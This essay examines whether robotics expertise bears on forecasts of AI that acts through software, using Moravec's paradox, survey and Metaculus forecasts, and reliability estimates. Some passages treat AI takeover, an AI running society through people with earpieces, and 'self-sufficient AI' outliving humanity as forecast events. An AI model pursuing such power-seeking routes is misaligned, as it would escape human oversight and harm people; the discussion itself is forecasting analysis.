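# Whether robotics expertise bears on forecasts of AI that acts through software, science and persuasion

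## The dispute over robots and AI forecasts

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when machines will be able to do the work that people do, and how much the world will change once they can. Roboticists often object to the bolder forecasts on the grounds that machines handle physical objects badly and are getting better at it slowly. People dispute how far this objection applies, because much of what forecasters hope for or fear from AI would come about through software, scientific research and persuasion, and it is not obvious that any of these requires robots.

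AI that works on a screen is now far ahead of AI that works in a kitchen. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and that AI systems have started to settle long-standing mathematical questions. Household robots have achieved nothing comparable. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research institute Epoch AI, rated six household chores and placed none of them beyond the laboratory. Folding basic laundry and tidying a bedroom came closest. No robot had cooked a pasta dish, or pulled a bag of rubbish out of an indoor bin and closed the bag. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes the figure in its title from Stanford's AI Index, a yearly review of the field.

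### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the observation that adult reasoning is easier to build into a machine than a small child's perception and movement. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily reach an adult standard at checkers or intelligence tests, yet lacked "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". In chess, for example, choosing a move is easy for a machine but picking up the piece and setting it down is hard, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026).

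How athletic a movement looks does not show how hard it is for a robot. Fortune (2025) reported from a conference where speakers described robots that can do backflips but still struggle with stairs or a glass of water. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a published debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says that dancing and other large movements are "just physics", while lifting an object requires exactly enough force to hold it without crushing it.

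Moravec's own explanation was that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing, balancing and grasping but very little time to refine abstract thought, so the skills that feel effortless to people are the ones evolution has refined most. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks this explanation captures something important but needs revising, because basic communication is also old, yet computers pass information to one another far faster than people do.

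Erdil's revised argument starts from the brain's storage capacity. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and one byte for each would come to 100 terabytes. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes by his count, some 250,000 times less, so it cannot contain the brain's learned settings. At most it holds a design for the brain and a method by which the brain learns within one lifetime. Erdil estimates that a brain performs between 10^23 and 10^25 arithmetic operations by the age of thirty. The largest AI systems already match or exceed that in training, with far more data. He infers that where people still do better, the brain must have the better learning method, and that evolution will have produced such methods only for skills that are old and mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction.

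Erdil calls the picture speculative, but he draws forecasts from it. Almost everyone walks about equally well. This makes walking look easy, but he takes it as a sign that evolution has refined the skill. In mathematical research and software engineering, the best people are far better than the ordinary practitioner, and he expects machines to take over such work early, along with the abstract parts of AI research. He expects machines to take longer to replace plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. He does not expect this delay for all in-person work, since teachers and pharmacists need no unusual dexterity. On this account, the reason robots lag is also a reason to expect machines to take over purely mental work first.

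Other explanations concern the conditions under which machines learn. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learned from an enormous stock of text that people had already written, and nobody has a comparable stock of recorded movement. TechRadar's *Robots in 2026* reports that Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, calls this shortfall a "100,000 year data gap". Learning by trial and error is also harder for robots. A language model can attempt a maths problem many times for very little money, and a wrong answer does no damage, whereas a robot's attempts require a real machine and can break things or hurt someone. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* makes this comparison using the example of self-driving cars. One participant in a developers' forum discussion, *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*, says fewer people try robotics because experiments on a useful two-legged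 robot start at perhaps $100,000, while anyone can write software on a $2,000 laptop.

If the gap is mostly due to a lack of data and money, more spending may close it. But spending alone might not be enough if evolution gave the brain a much better way of learning to move.

Narayanan doubts that the paradox describes a real pattern. He argues that nobody has ever tested it, and that a fair test would need a sample of all tasks, scored for how hard they are for people and for machines. Researchers focus on tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, like football, or hard for people and easy for machines, like searching the whole web. They ignore the countless tasks that are easy for both, like tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, like predicting share prices. Leaving those out makes human and machine difficulty appear to run in opposite directions, even if they don't across all tasks.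 He also notes that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until it improved abruptly around 2012, using ideas that mostly dated from the 1980s.

He seems right that the paradox is not a law that ranks future breakthroughs. Household robots do lag behind software now, but his argument means we can't be sure they will continue to. The dispute over forecasts is mostly about whether a given outcome depends on a particular skill, while the paradox concerns how hard that skill is to build.

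### The event, the machine and the expert

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the idea for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He wanted a term that would cover systems "lacking many abilities humans have", so long as they could bring about the change. His fuller definition offers alternatives, any one of which is enough:

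- AI able to do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition
- AI able to do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI that drives the transition itself

Physical work is prominent in the clause about jobs. The clause about scientists also implies it, because Karnofsky asks for AI that performs all their necessary functions, and many scientists work with their hands. His colleague Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the short definition misunderstand it. The industrial revolution is also an imprecise yardstick. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019),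 which compares such definitions, nobody has made clear what change on that scale would look like.

Purely cognitive AI acts only through computers and through what it tells people. It can write programs, design an experiment, order supplies or talk a technician through a repair, but an AI that steers a warehouse arm or flies a drone is not purely cognitive. The disputed case is AI that is both purely cognitive and transformative. Cotra conveyed the scale that some people have in mind when she told Robert Wiblin that AI "automating all intellectual activity" could well make the world of 2050 as different from today's as today's is from that of hunter-gatherers.

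A roboticist is someone who researches or builds robots, whatever their view of AI. Moravec and Goldberg are roboticists, and so is a start-up engineer who promises a household humanoid within two years. Lee is not, although he has written about self-driving cars for years and is among the clearest sceptics about how fast machines will master the physical world.

### Three positions

One camp holds that the difficulty of building robots limits forecasts of labour automation and very little else. Its central argument comes from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 report by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which *Situational Awareness Summarized* condenses. He argues that a huge acceleration in AI requires only machines that can do AI research, not machines that can do everything, and his argument does not involve robots. A few more years of growth in computing capacity might support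 as many as 100 million automated researchers, each as capable as a human one, and they might make a decade of progress in a year.

When a plan does require physical work, this camp can answer that an AI able to pay, persuade or instruct people could get them to do it long before robots could. On this view, a roboticist may be entirely right that no machine will rewire a house before 2050, but that prediction bears only on when electricians' work will be automated.

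The opposing camp holds that research, industry and power all depend on the physical world, so whatever slows machines there also slows progress in those areas. Lee says anything physical takes far longer than software because people have to build factories, win regulators' approval and maintain the machines. According to an article in Inference Magazine, a computer can check whether an automated AI researcher is any good, but finding out whether a new artificial muscle or touch sensor will survive a month of hard use requires building it and wearing it out. The article argues that more intelligence would reduce the number of rounds of prototyping and testing, but the remaining rounds would set the pace of research. A critic of Aschenbrenner argues in Nautilus that much knowledge is in people's heads or in the properties of objects, where no algorithm can reach it.

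Lee thinks that if every semiconductor worker vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because so much of the craft was never written down. An AI's power would then depend on industry, since an AI that meant to do without people would have to keep the power stations and chip plants running itself. Cotra calls an AI that can do this "self-sufficient AI".

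The bottleneck argument requires only that each route include at least one slow physical step, one that cannot be completed inside a computer. It fails for any route that has no such step, or whose physical steps people can do quickly. Lee grants that an AI might run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them affordably. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, and hopes they would refuse. Much of his disagreement with the other camp is therefore about how many people an AI would need and whether it could get them.

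Binder rejects the expectation, which both camps tend to share, that robots will trail far behind AI. He argues that a system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since jobs like animation and mechanical engineering require understanding space and motion. Aschenbrenner leans this way too, and his critic in Nautilus complains that he expects AI to "solve robotics". If Binder is right, robots would work well soon after such AI arrived, so a roboticist's reasons for doubting that robots will work well soon would also be reasons for doubting that such AI will arrive soon.

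The arithmetic is short. Suppose a forecaster accepts that, if AI can do all remote work by 2035, there is a 90% chance of capable robots by 2040. Suppose she also accepts a roboticist's estimate that the chance of capable robots by 2040 is only 10%. With P for probability and a vertical bar for "given",

P(robots by 2040) ≥ P(AI by 2035) × P(robots by 2040 | AI by 2035)

so the chance of such AI by 2035 can be no higher than 0.10 / 0.90, or about 11%. Binder's position sounds the most dismissive of roboticists, yet it gives their doubt the widest reach. The forecaster must either lower her forecast for AI or decide that the roboticist's 10% is too low, perhaps because the roboticist never pictured an AI of that kind at the controls.

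### Physical limits and robotics expertise

People on every side of this dispute conflate whether the physical world slows AI's effects with whether roboticists know by how much. The physical world could slow AI a great deal even if roboticists have no special knowledge of the delay. A new drug, for example, spends years in trials because diseases and side effects take time to appear, and people who run trials are the ones to ask about that. A process engineer would be the person to ask how long a chip plant takes to start up.

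Even the spread of robots depends only partly on robotics. Six years before his debate with Cotra, Lee thought the company Starship's pavement delivery robots would soon be everywhere, but they still aren't. He attributes this to some mixture of reliability, repair work, human labour and thin margins, and a roboticist has inside knowledge of perhaps half of these factors.

Roboticists could also be entirely right about household robots without this having any bearing on AI that works through software. Some of them do make broader claims. In Brooks (2017), Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, rejected forecasts of mass job losses and praised a case against treating AI as an existential threat. He also holds that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, which is a claim about research in general. It may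 be true, but a career in robotics is weaker support for it than for a claim about robot grippers.

A forecaster can assess a roboticist's objection by first writing down the event she is forecasting, since "AI speeds up science tenfold" and "machines do most jobs" require very different amounts of manual work. She then splits the objection into separate doubts and keeps those that would apply to an AI with no body. Next, she traces each route by which such an AI could have its effect, from AI research through laboratory science and industry to a bid for power, and looks for physical steps. For each step, she asks who could do it if robots could not, and how long it would take them.

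The forecaster changes her numbers only after that, and she does better to keep them as conditional forecasts, which are probabilities given that something else has happened. An example is the probability of capable robots by 2035 given human-level cognitive AI. She does best to decide at the end how much weight the roboticist's views deserve, when she knows which questions she would be asking.

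## Say which event is being forecast

People use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for anything from AI that does the computer-based work of AI researchers to machines that do all work, including housework. So a forecaster can't tell whether a roboticist's objection applies until she has specified which event she is forecasting.

At least seven events turn up under such headings. Ordered roughly by how much manual work they involve, they are:

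| Event | Manual work in the definition? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do all AI research | No | The work is code, experiments on chips and reading results |
| AI can do all remote work | No | It covers only what a person could do through a computer |
| Explosive economic growth | Not by name | Output counts houses and meals as well as software |
| AI takeover | Not by name | An AI could hold power while people did its manual work |
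| Machines can do every task | Yes | Wiring a house is a task |
| Machines can do every occupation | Yes | Electrician is an occupation |
| Self-sufficient AI | Yes | Nobody is left to do the manual work |

An event whose definition leaves out manual work may still require it, since somebody has to build the data centres. But the definition determines whether a roboticist's doubt counts against the forecast directly or only through a further argument about bottlenecks.

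Some of the boldest current forecasts concern AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that a system able to "autonomously build its own successor" would exist by the end of 2028. The evidence for such forecasts also comes from software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures on its own work: AI accounted for more than 80% of the code that the company approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025, and the share of research and development that AI completed under only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. But it also notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. None of the evidence on either side involves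 robots. Clark's event would require factories if "build" included making the chips, but the natural reading is that the system trains its successor on existing chips.

Remote work is a wider category. Cotra told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that she thinks in terms of "top-human-expert-dominating AI", the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's phrase for a system that beats every human expert at anything a person could do remotely from a computer. Her examples include remote virology. Such an AI could plan an experiment better than any virologist, but the definition doesn't require it to do the physical lab work.

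Explosive growth means an economy growing many times faster than the 2% or so a year that rich countries have managed for over a century. That definition doesn't mention robots, but people who expect such growth usually picture AIs and robots doing everything needed to make more AIs and robots. Takeover is even vaguer. Cotra finds it unclear what would count, and thinks an AI might keep firm control of the world while depending on people for key physical tasks. This is partly why she prefers to forecast self-sufficient AI, which is easier to define. Her test is whether the AIs could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every person dropped dead. The answer depends on deployment as well as ability. AIs that could run the power stations may still fail the test if people run them all and too few robots exist to take over. A roboticist who doubts that factories can make enough robots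 therefore has an argument against this forecast, even if a few excellent robots exist.

### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues, and asked about human-level AI in two ways. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines.

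The 2023 answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, 69 years later. AI Impacts collected newer answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, the dates are now 2042 and 2098. About 10% of the researchers invited replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. The researchers who ran the survey think it probably underweights people at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

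The 56 years between AI researchers' forecasts for tasks (2042) and occupations (2098) shouldn't be read as the time robots will need to catch up with AI that does mental work, because on the literal wording both questions include physical work such as plumbing. An AI that could do every task could do the tasks that make up any job, so the two questions describe nearly the same ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether respondents really expect AI that does everything better than people to go unused for generations, including two generations in which it also does the AI research.

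Grace and colleagues found the gap surprising too, and wrote: "We do not know what accounts for this gap". From testing the questions, they think it possible that some people had physical manipulation in mind for occupations but not for tasks. That would be the robot explanation, and it would make 2042 something like a date for screen work. But they list other candidates:

- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
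- Before they dated full automation, the occupations group had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking through particular jobs may have pushed their dates back.
- Some may have answered when employers will adopt the machines, although the question told them not to.

The jobs that people named as last to be automated count against the idea that they gave late dates because of robots, since many had just named desk jobs. The largest group was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and arts, media and sport with 39. Healthcare includes surgeons, and some scientists work with their hands, but construction, repair and cleaning were not in the top five.

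Their forecasts for single tasks support the same conclusion. They expected AI to have a 50% chance of being able to physically wire a new home in 17 years, prove theorems worth publishing in a top journal in 22, and solve famous open problems in mathematics in 27. They expected it to fold laundry within ten years. AI has progressed far faster in mathematics than they expected. So the sample didn't hold Moravec's paradox as a settled belief, and the paradox is unlikely to explain the gap between the sample's two headline dates.

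### The framing effect

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by how a question is worded, when its subject stays the same. For example, in the AI Impacts surveys, half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for an event to reach a given probability, such as 50%. The other half estimated the probability of the same event within a given number of years, such as 20. For machines that can do every task, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away and the second group put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight.

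None of that difference can be due to robots, because both halves were given the same definition. If turning the question round is enough to double the forecast wait, then most of the gap between two questions that also differ in wording, instructions and preceding questions could easily come from framing. Framing may not account for that much, since 17 years is a lot less than 56, but the possibility makes the full 56 years a poor estimate of how long robots will take.

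The gap also does not come from asking two different kinds of people, since the survey sends most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, as Grace explains in *FAQ*. The gap has shrunk quickly, from 104 years in the 2022 survey to 69 and then 56. If it measures how far AI researchers expect robots to lag, they nearly halved their estimate in three rounds. That is possible, but it seems at least as likely that respondents' interpretations of an ambiguous question changed between surveys.

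A survey could settle the matter by asking one random group about every task that people can do on a computer and another about every task, including manual ones, with all else the same. Without such a survey, it is safer to treat the two dates as two forecasts of the same event. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* does this, pooling both questions into a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The range is so wide that it hardly counts as a forecast, but it does show how much uncertainty the answers leave.

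Even specialists misstate the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the 69-year gap as a framing effect but describes the earlier milestone as AI that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts asked its respondents about "every task", done "better" and "more cheaply". Replacing "every" with "most" drops the hardest manual work from the earlier milestone, which makes the gap look much less strange than it is.

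### A forecast with the robots left out

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record at prediction). Its definition of AGI excludes manual work. A system qualifies if, in every "primarily non-physical occupation", it beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The event being forecast is that most of the panel agrees such a system exists. In answers from April and May, the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

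The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. To include it, the forecaster finds the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. That is midway between the 50% point in 2050 and the 75% point in 2065, so around 2057. This estimate is crude because it combines the medians of separate answers, but it is closer to what AI Impacts measures.

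A panel forecasting AI without manual work gives a date about 15 years later than AI researchers who were asked about every task, including manual work. If manual work were the main thing delaying these dates, the panel's date should be earlier. The dates evidently depend more on who was asked, the high 90th-percentile bar, and the requirement that a majority of the panel agree someone has cleared it than on whether the definition includes robots.

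The same panel also forecast AI's effect on society, using a scale that Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture, and Level 10 is on a par with the rise of humans. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that AI will be at Level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance that it will be at Level 10, which makes 35% for Level 9 or above. Yet their chance of AGI by 2039 comes to only about 20% (0.80 × 0.25). Averages and medians don't compare exactly, and a few confident panellists can pull an average up. Still, the panel seems to think that AI could affect society as much as agriculture did before it can match the best professionals at desk work, let alone at manual work. These experts apparently don't treat an ability such as AGI as a precondition for Transformative AI.

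### Worked example: two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast dates and probabilities. It has two long-running questions about AGI, and only one involves a robot.

The easier question opened in January 2020 as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and its title now refers to a "weakly general" system. One unified system has to pass four tests:

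- hold a conversation well enough to win a silver medal in a chatbot contest, the Loebner Prize
- score 90% on puzzles that turn on what a pronoun refers to
- beat three quarters of students on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from under 100 hours of play and explore all 24 rooms

All of this takes place on a screen. The harder question omits the word "weakly". Its criteria, which *When will the first general AI system be devised* repeats on the prediction site Manifold, include tests of expert knowledge and a two-hour Turing test in which hostile judges can send text, images and audio. The system must also demonstrate, at least once, that it can control a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions.

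On 30 October 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed an estimate of October 2027 for the easier question and June 2033 for the harder one, a gap of 5 years and 8 months. The middle half of the probability for the harder question ran from October 2028 to June 2045. These dates don't show how much of the gap is due to the harder question's requirement that the AI be able to assemble a model Ferrari using a robot.

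The harder question resolves only when a system has met every criterion, so for any date

P(everything) = P(the other tests) × P(robot task | the other tests)

If forecasters think it 80% likely that a robot could build the kit by the time a system has passed the other tests, then those other tests reach even odds on the date when the chance of everything is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. The published estimates put 25% at October 2028 and 50% at June 2033. A straight line between those points reaches 40% in the summer of 2031. Without the robot task, then, the estimate for the harder question would be almost two years earlier, which is about a third of the gap. Other assumptions give other shares:

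| Chance of the robot task, given the other tests | Even odds on the other tests alone | Share of the gap due to the robot task |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | around the end of 2032 | about 8% |
| 80% | summer 2031 | about a third |
| 60% | autumn 2029 | about two thirds |

For the robot task to account for the whole gap, that chance would have to be below 50%. Metaculus doesn't publish it, so the forecaster has to estimate it. A third or less seems the better guess. One success is enough, so the robot can be slow, expensive and liable to break down the next day, and most of what roboticists say about reliability and cost doesn't apply. Their doubt about fine handling still matters, because a model kit has many small parts. A forecaster who takes that doubt very seriously might defend 60%.

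The rest of the gap comes from tests that don't involve hands. The knowledge exams should add little, because AI systems now do well on exams. The two-hour hostile Turing test probably adds a lot, because a judge can ask the system for something its maker forbids or check whether it makes mistakes the way people do, and AI companies have little to gain from training a product to pass as human. A delay in passing this test may therefore reflect what companies want to build as much as what they can build.

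The dates also move for reasons that are hard to trace to robots. The forecast for the harder question was April 2030 in a copy from February 2025 and September 2032 in one that Longterm Wiki stored in March 2026. The forecast for the easier question, which doesn't involve a robot, was May 2027 in July 2025. By July 2026 it had moved to August 2028 and the harder one was at October 2032, a gap of a little over four years. The gap had narrowed by about a year and a half in nine months, mostly because the date for the easier question got later.

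The Ferrari clause also shows that definitions that include manual work can differ greatly. AI Impacts asked respondents to imagine machines that do every task more cheaply than people, so their forecasts depend on what robots cost to buy and repair and how long they last. Cotra's test requires enough robots to maintain the power supply and the chip plants. A roboticist could consistently expect a machine to satisfy the Ferrari clause by 2030 and doubt that cheap robots will do every task before 2070.

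### Two people, one date

Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel at a New York conference where the moderator asked whether AGI was more likely than not by 2030, defining it as AI that can do everything humans can do. Seven or eight of the roughly ten panelists raised their hands. He later asked whether AI would create or destroy more jobs over the next ten years, and eight said it would create more. When Cotra asked how the two answers fit together, people backed away from the definition, and some said we more or less have AGI already. Much of the panel had forecast an easier event than the one the moderator defined.

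The same thing happens when one side is a roboticist. Suppose a forecaster says that AGI will arrive around 2032, citing progress in software, and a roboticist says around 2060, citing the state of robot hands. The forecaster means AI that can do all remote work, and the roboticist means AI that can do all work, but neither says so. Out of respect for his expertise, she moves her forecast to 2046, halfway between the two dates.

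Had they written down both events, the numbers might have looked like this:

| | All remote work | All work |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | 2032 | 2045 |
| Roboticist | 2035 | 2060 |

They disagree by three years about remote work and by fifteen about all work. Robotics expertise bears on the second disagreement, so she might well move her forecast for all work from 2045 towards his 2060. By splitting the difference on "AGI", she has instead pushed her forecast for remote work back by 14 years because of evidence about grippers, to a date later than either of them believes. If she is using that forecast to decide how soon AI companies need better safeguards against software agents, she will set the deadline too late by both of their estimates.

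Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake. A forecaster who has learned that robots are irrelevant to AI research may dismiss a roboticist's objection to her forecast of self-sufficient AI, where building capable robots is most of the difficulty.

Scott Alexander avoids much of this in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* by splitting his forecast in two. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. He then separately forecasts how long it will take after that for AI to actually do half of those jobs, with a 50% chance that it takes less than ten years. A reader can therefore dispute one number and still accept the other. It is unclear whether his definition covers jobs like laboratory biology, which is knowledge work but can't be done from home. Specifying "remote" jobs would settle that, though the 90% threshold may be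 loose enough that it doesn't matter.

A forecaster could follow him and write, for instance, that by the end of 2035 a company will sell AI that can do 90% of the tasks people now do remotely, for no more than the people cost. This wording makes clear whether physical work counts, whether a single demonstration is enough, and what price is acceptable. Transformative AI is harder to forecast this precisely, because its definition specifies how large a change AI must cause but not how. A forecaster has to add how she expects the change to happen, such as through faster research, and a roboticist's doubts bear on her forecast only if they affect that route.

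## Test which of the roboticist's doubts apply to AI without a body

An objection from a roboticist usually contains several doubts. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) gives a dozen reasons to disbelieve the chief executives who promise humanoid robots that can do whatever a person does. Most are about the robots' bodies. The robots grasp slowly, usually with a simple pinch, they can't get up after a fall, their batteries last minutes, and it isn't safe to stand near them while they walk. Two are about who controls the robots. In live demonstrations of robots handling objects, a person steers the robot remotely, and the companies plan to run robots in customers' homes the same way. One is about adoption. A chief executive has promised humanoids in 10% of US households by 2030, and Brooks knows of no technology that has spread nearly that fast.

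A forecaster of purely cognitive AI can ignore the batteries, but she has to think about control and adoption. What roboticists say falls into four kinds of doubt:

- robots' hands, sense of touch, power supply and durability are poor
- robots have little data to learn from
- a working demonstration takes decades to become a dependable and widely used product
- intelligence itself needs a body

### Bodies and data

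The doubt about hardware hardly applies to AI without a body. Inference Magazine cites about 17,000 touch receptors in a human hand, against 94 sensors in one made by the robot company Unitree. That gap will hold back a robot plumber but not a program that writes other programs. If an AI's plan requires manual work at some point, the roboticist's doubt implies that people will probably have to do it, so the forecaster has to ask how many people the plan needs.

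The shortage of data doesn't slow AI that programs or does mathematics either. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a position paper on robots run by general-purpose AI models, describes a project in which 50 people spent twelve months collecting about 350 hours of robot movement. By contrast, OpenAI trained an early programming model on code from 54 million public repositories.

But the reason behind the shortage does apply to some desk work. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, software agents have done well because they can read and change their surroundings directly, check results automatically, learn from plentiful data, and practise in copies of their environment that are easy to reset. Robots lack all four advantages, and some remote jobs lack one or two. When AI operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, for example, the tasks it can finish are 40 to 100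 times shorter than in programming and reasoning. A roboticist who says that AI learns slowly where each attempt takes a lot of time or money and results are hard to check may therefore be right about work that needs no robot, such as running a company or negotiating a treaty.

### From demonstration to deployment

Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, warns against confusing four speeds. A new research idea needs ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype can build in months. Deployment at scale takes 20 years or more even for software, because some businesses wait to see how others do and some don't want to change. Reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of continuous deployment. One of his examples is Linux, a free operating system that began in 1991 but that Microsoft did not adopt until 2012. He says hardware takes even longer.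 He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987, and the leading company, Waymo, now has a licence for about 4,000 cars in San Francisco.

This doubt applies to AI without a body, since Brooks makes the claim about software too. How much it matters depends on how many people have to adopt the AI before the forecast event happens. For AI to do half of all office work, thousands of companies would have to reorganise, and twenty years is a reasonable starting estimate for that. Automating AI research requires only that a few companies use their own product. At Anthropic, AI went from writing very little of the approved code to writing most of it in 16 months. Brooks could rightly answer that one company's code is not deployment at scale, but the forecast about AI research doesn't depend on that.

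Brooks says forecasters go wrong when they assume that one of these processes moves as fast as another. Forecasters can also wrongly assume that a fast process will take as long as a slow one. Fifty years may be a fair estimate for reshaping an economy but a very poor one for an event inside a laboratory.

Binder disputes the estimate for the economy as well. He expects AI workers to spread the way skilled employees do when firms hire them, faster than cars or railways did, and notes that people have taken up generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet. He also says a few years of delay matter little when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. His comparison with hiring works only for AI that can take over a whole job, which current systems rarely can. But Brooks's estimate comes from examples he chose, and when a reader asked whether generative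 AI might be shortening the cycle, he accused the reader of making the "this time is different mistake". That reply doesn't address the evidence on how fast people are adopting generative AI.

For a forecaster of AI research, the research time scale may matter more than the deployment one. In his scorecard, Brooks says language models lack a memory that lasts beyond the current conversation and will probably need a way to keep updating themselves as they work. If that takes an idea nobody has had yet, his estimate of ten to twenty years applies to AI without a body as much as to robots. The wait could be short if the idea is already in a published paper, as the one behind language models was when he made his first predictions. His robotics expertise gives him no special insight into which is true.

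### Does reliability take as long for software?

Driving is the usual example of how long it takes to turn a good demonstration into a reliable service. A car that copes with 99% of situations makes a good demonstration, but carrying the public may require 99.99%, which means eliminating 99 of every 100 remaining failures. Waymo still relies on people to handle its remaining failures. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, counts three groups of them: staff who answer passengers' calls, staff who send the cars instructions, and gig workers who go out to close doors left open. When the power failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sent so many requests for human confirmation that a backlog built up and stationary cars blocked junctions.

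Software agents have a similar gap between working sometimes and working dependably. METR measures an AI's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that the longest 50% horizons measured by 2026 exceeded ten hours, and that METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Horizons at 80% success are several times shorter.

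A rough model shows what this could imply for higher standards. Let p be the chance of success on a task of length t, let h be the 50% horizon, and suppose that the logarithm of the odds of success falls steadily as the logarithm of the task's length grows:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × ln(h / t)

Here β is a constant that sets how steeply success falls. The left side is 1.39 at 80% success, 4.60 at 99% and 9.21 at 99.99%. So if the 80% horizon is r times shorter than the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is r^3.3 times shorter and the 99.99% horizon is r^6.6 times shorter. For a 50% horizon of ten hours, with horizons doubling every four months as they have on METR's revised tasks since 2023, this gives:

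| Gap between the 50% and 80% horizons | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.99% horizon | Wait until ten-hour tasks succeed 99.99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 hours 20 minutes | 16 minutes | 24 seconds | 3.5 years |
| 5 times | 2 hours | 3 minutes | under a second | 5 years |

These figures are very uncertain because they extrapolate from two points into a region without measurements, where observing a failure rate of one in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of attempts. They also depend on the gap between horizons staying the same as AI improves. But they suggest that the lesson from driving transfers, with a delay of a few years instead of the decades driving has taken, because software agents have been improving so quickly.

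Many uses of software don't need a 99.99% success rate on the first attempt. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, notices its failures, can undo them, and fails for unrelated reasons each time, the chance that six attempts all fail is 0.2^6, or about 0.006%. Retrying is much harder for robots outside a simulation. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports tests of GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026, on simulated and real robots. On RoboDojo, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, Astra's success rate roughly tripled when the researchers allowed it up to ten times the usual number of steps, because it could spot a failed action and try something else. Extra steps didn't help as readily on real robots, because of safety rules, mechanical limits and the need to act in time.

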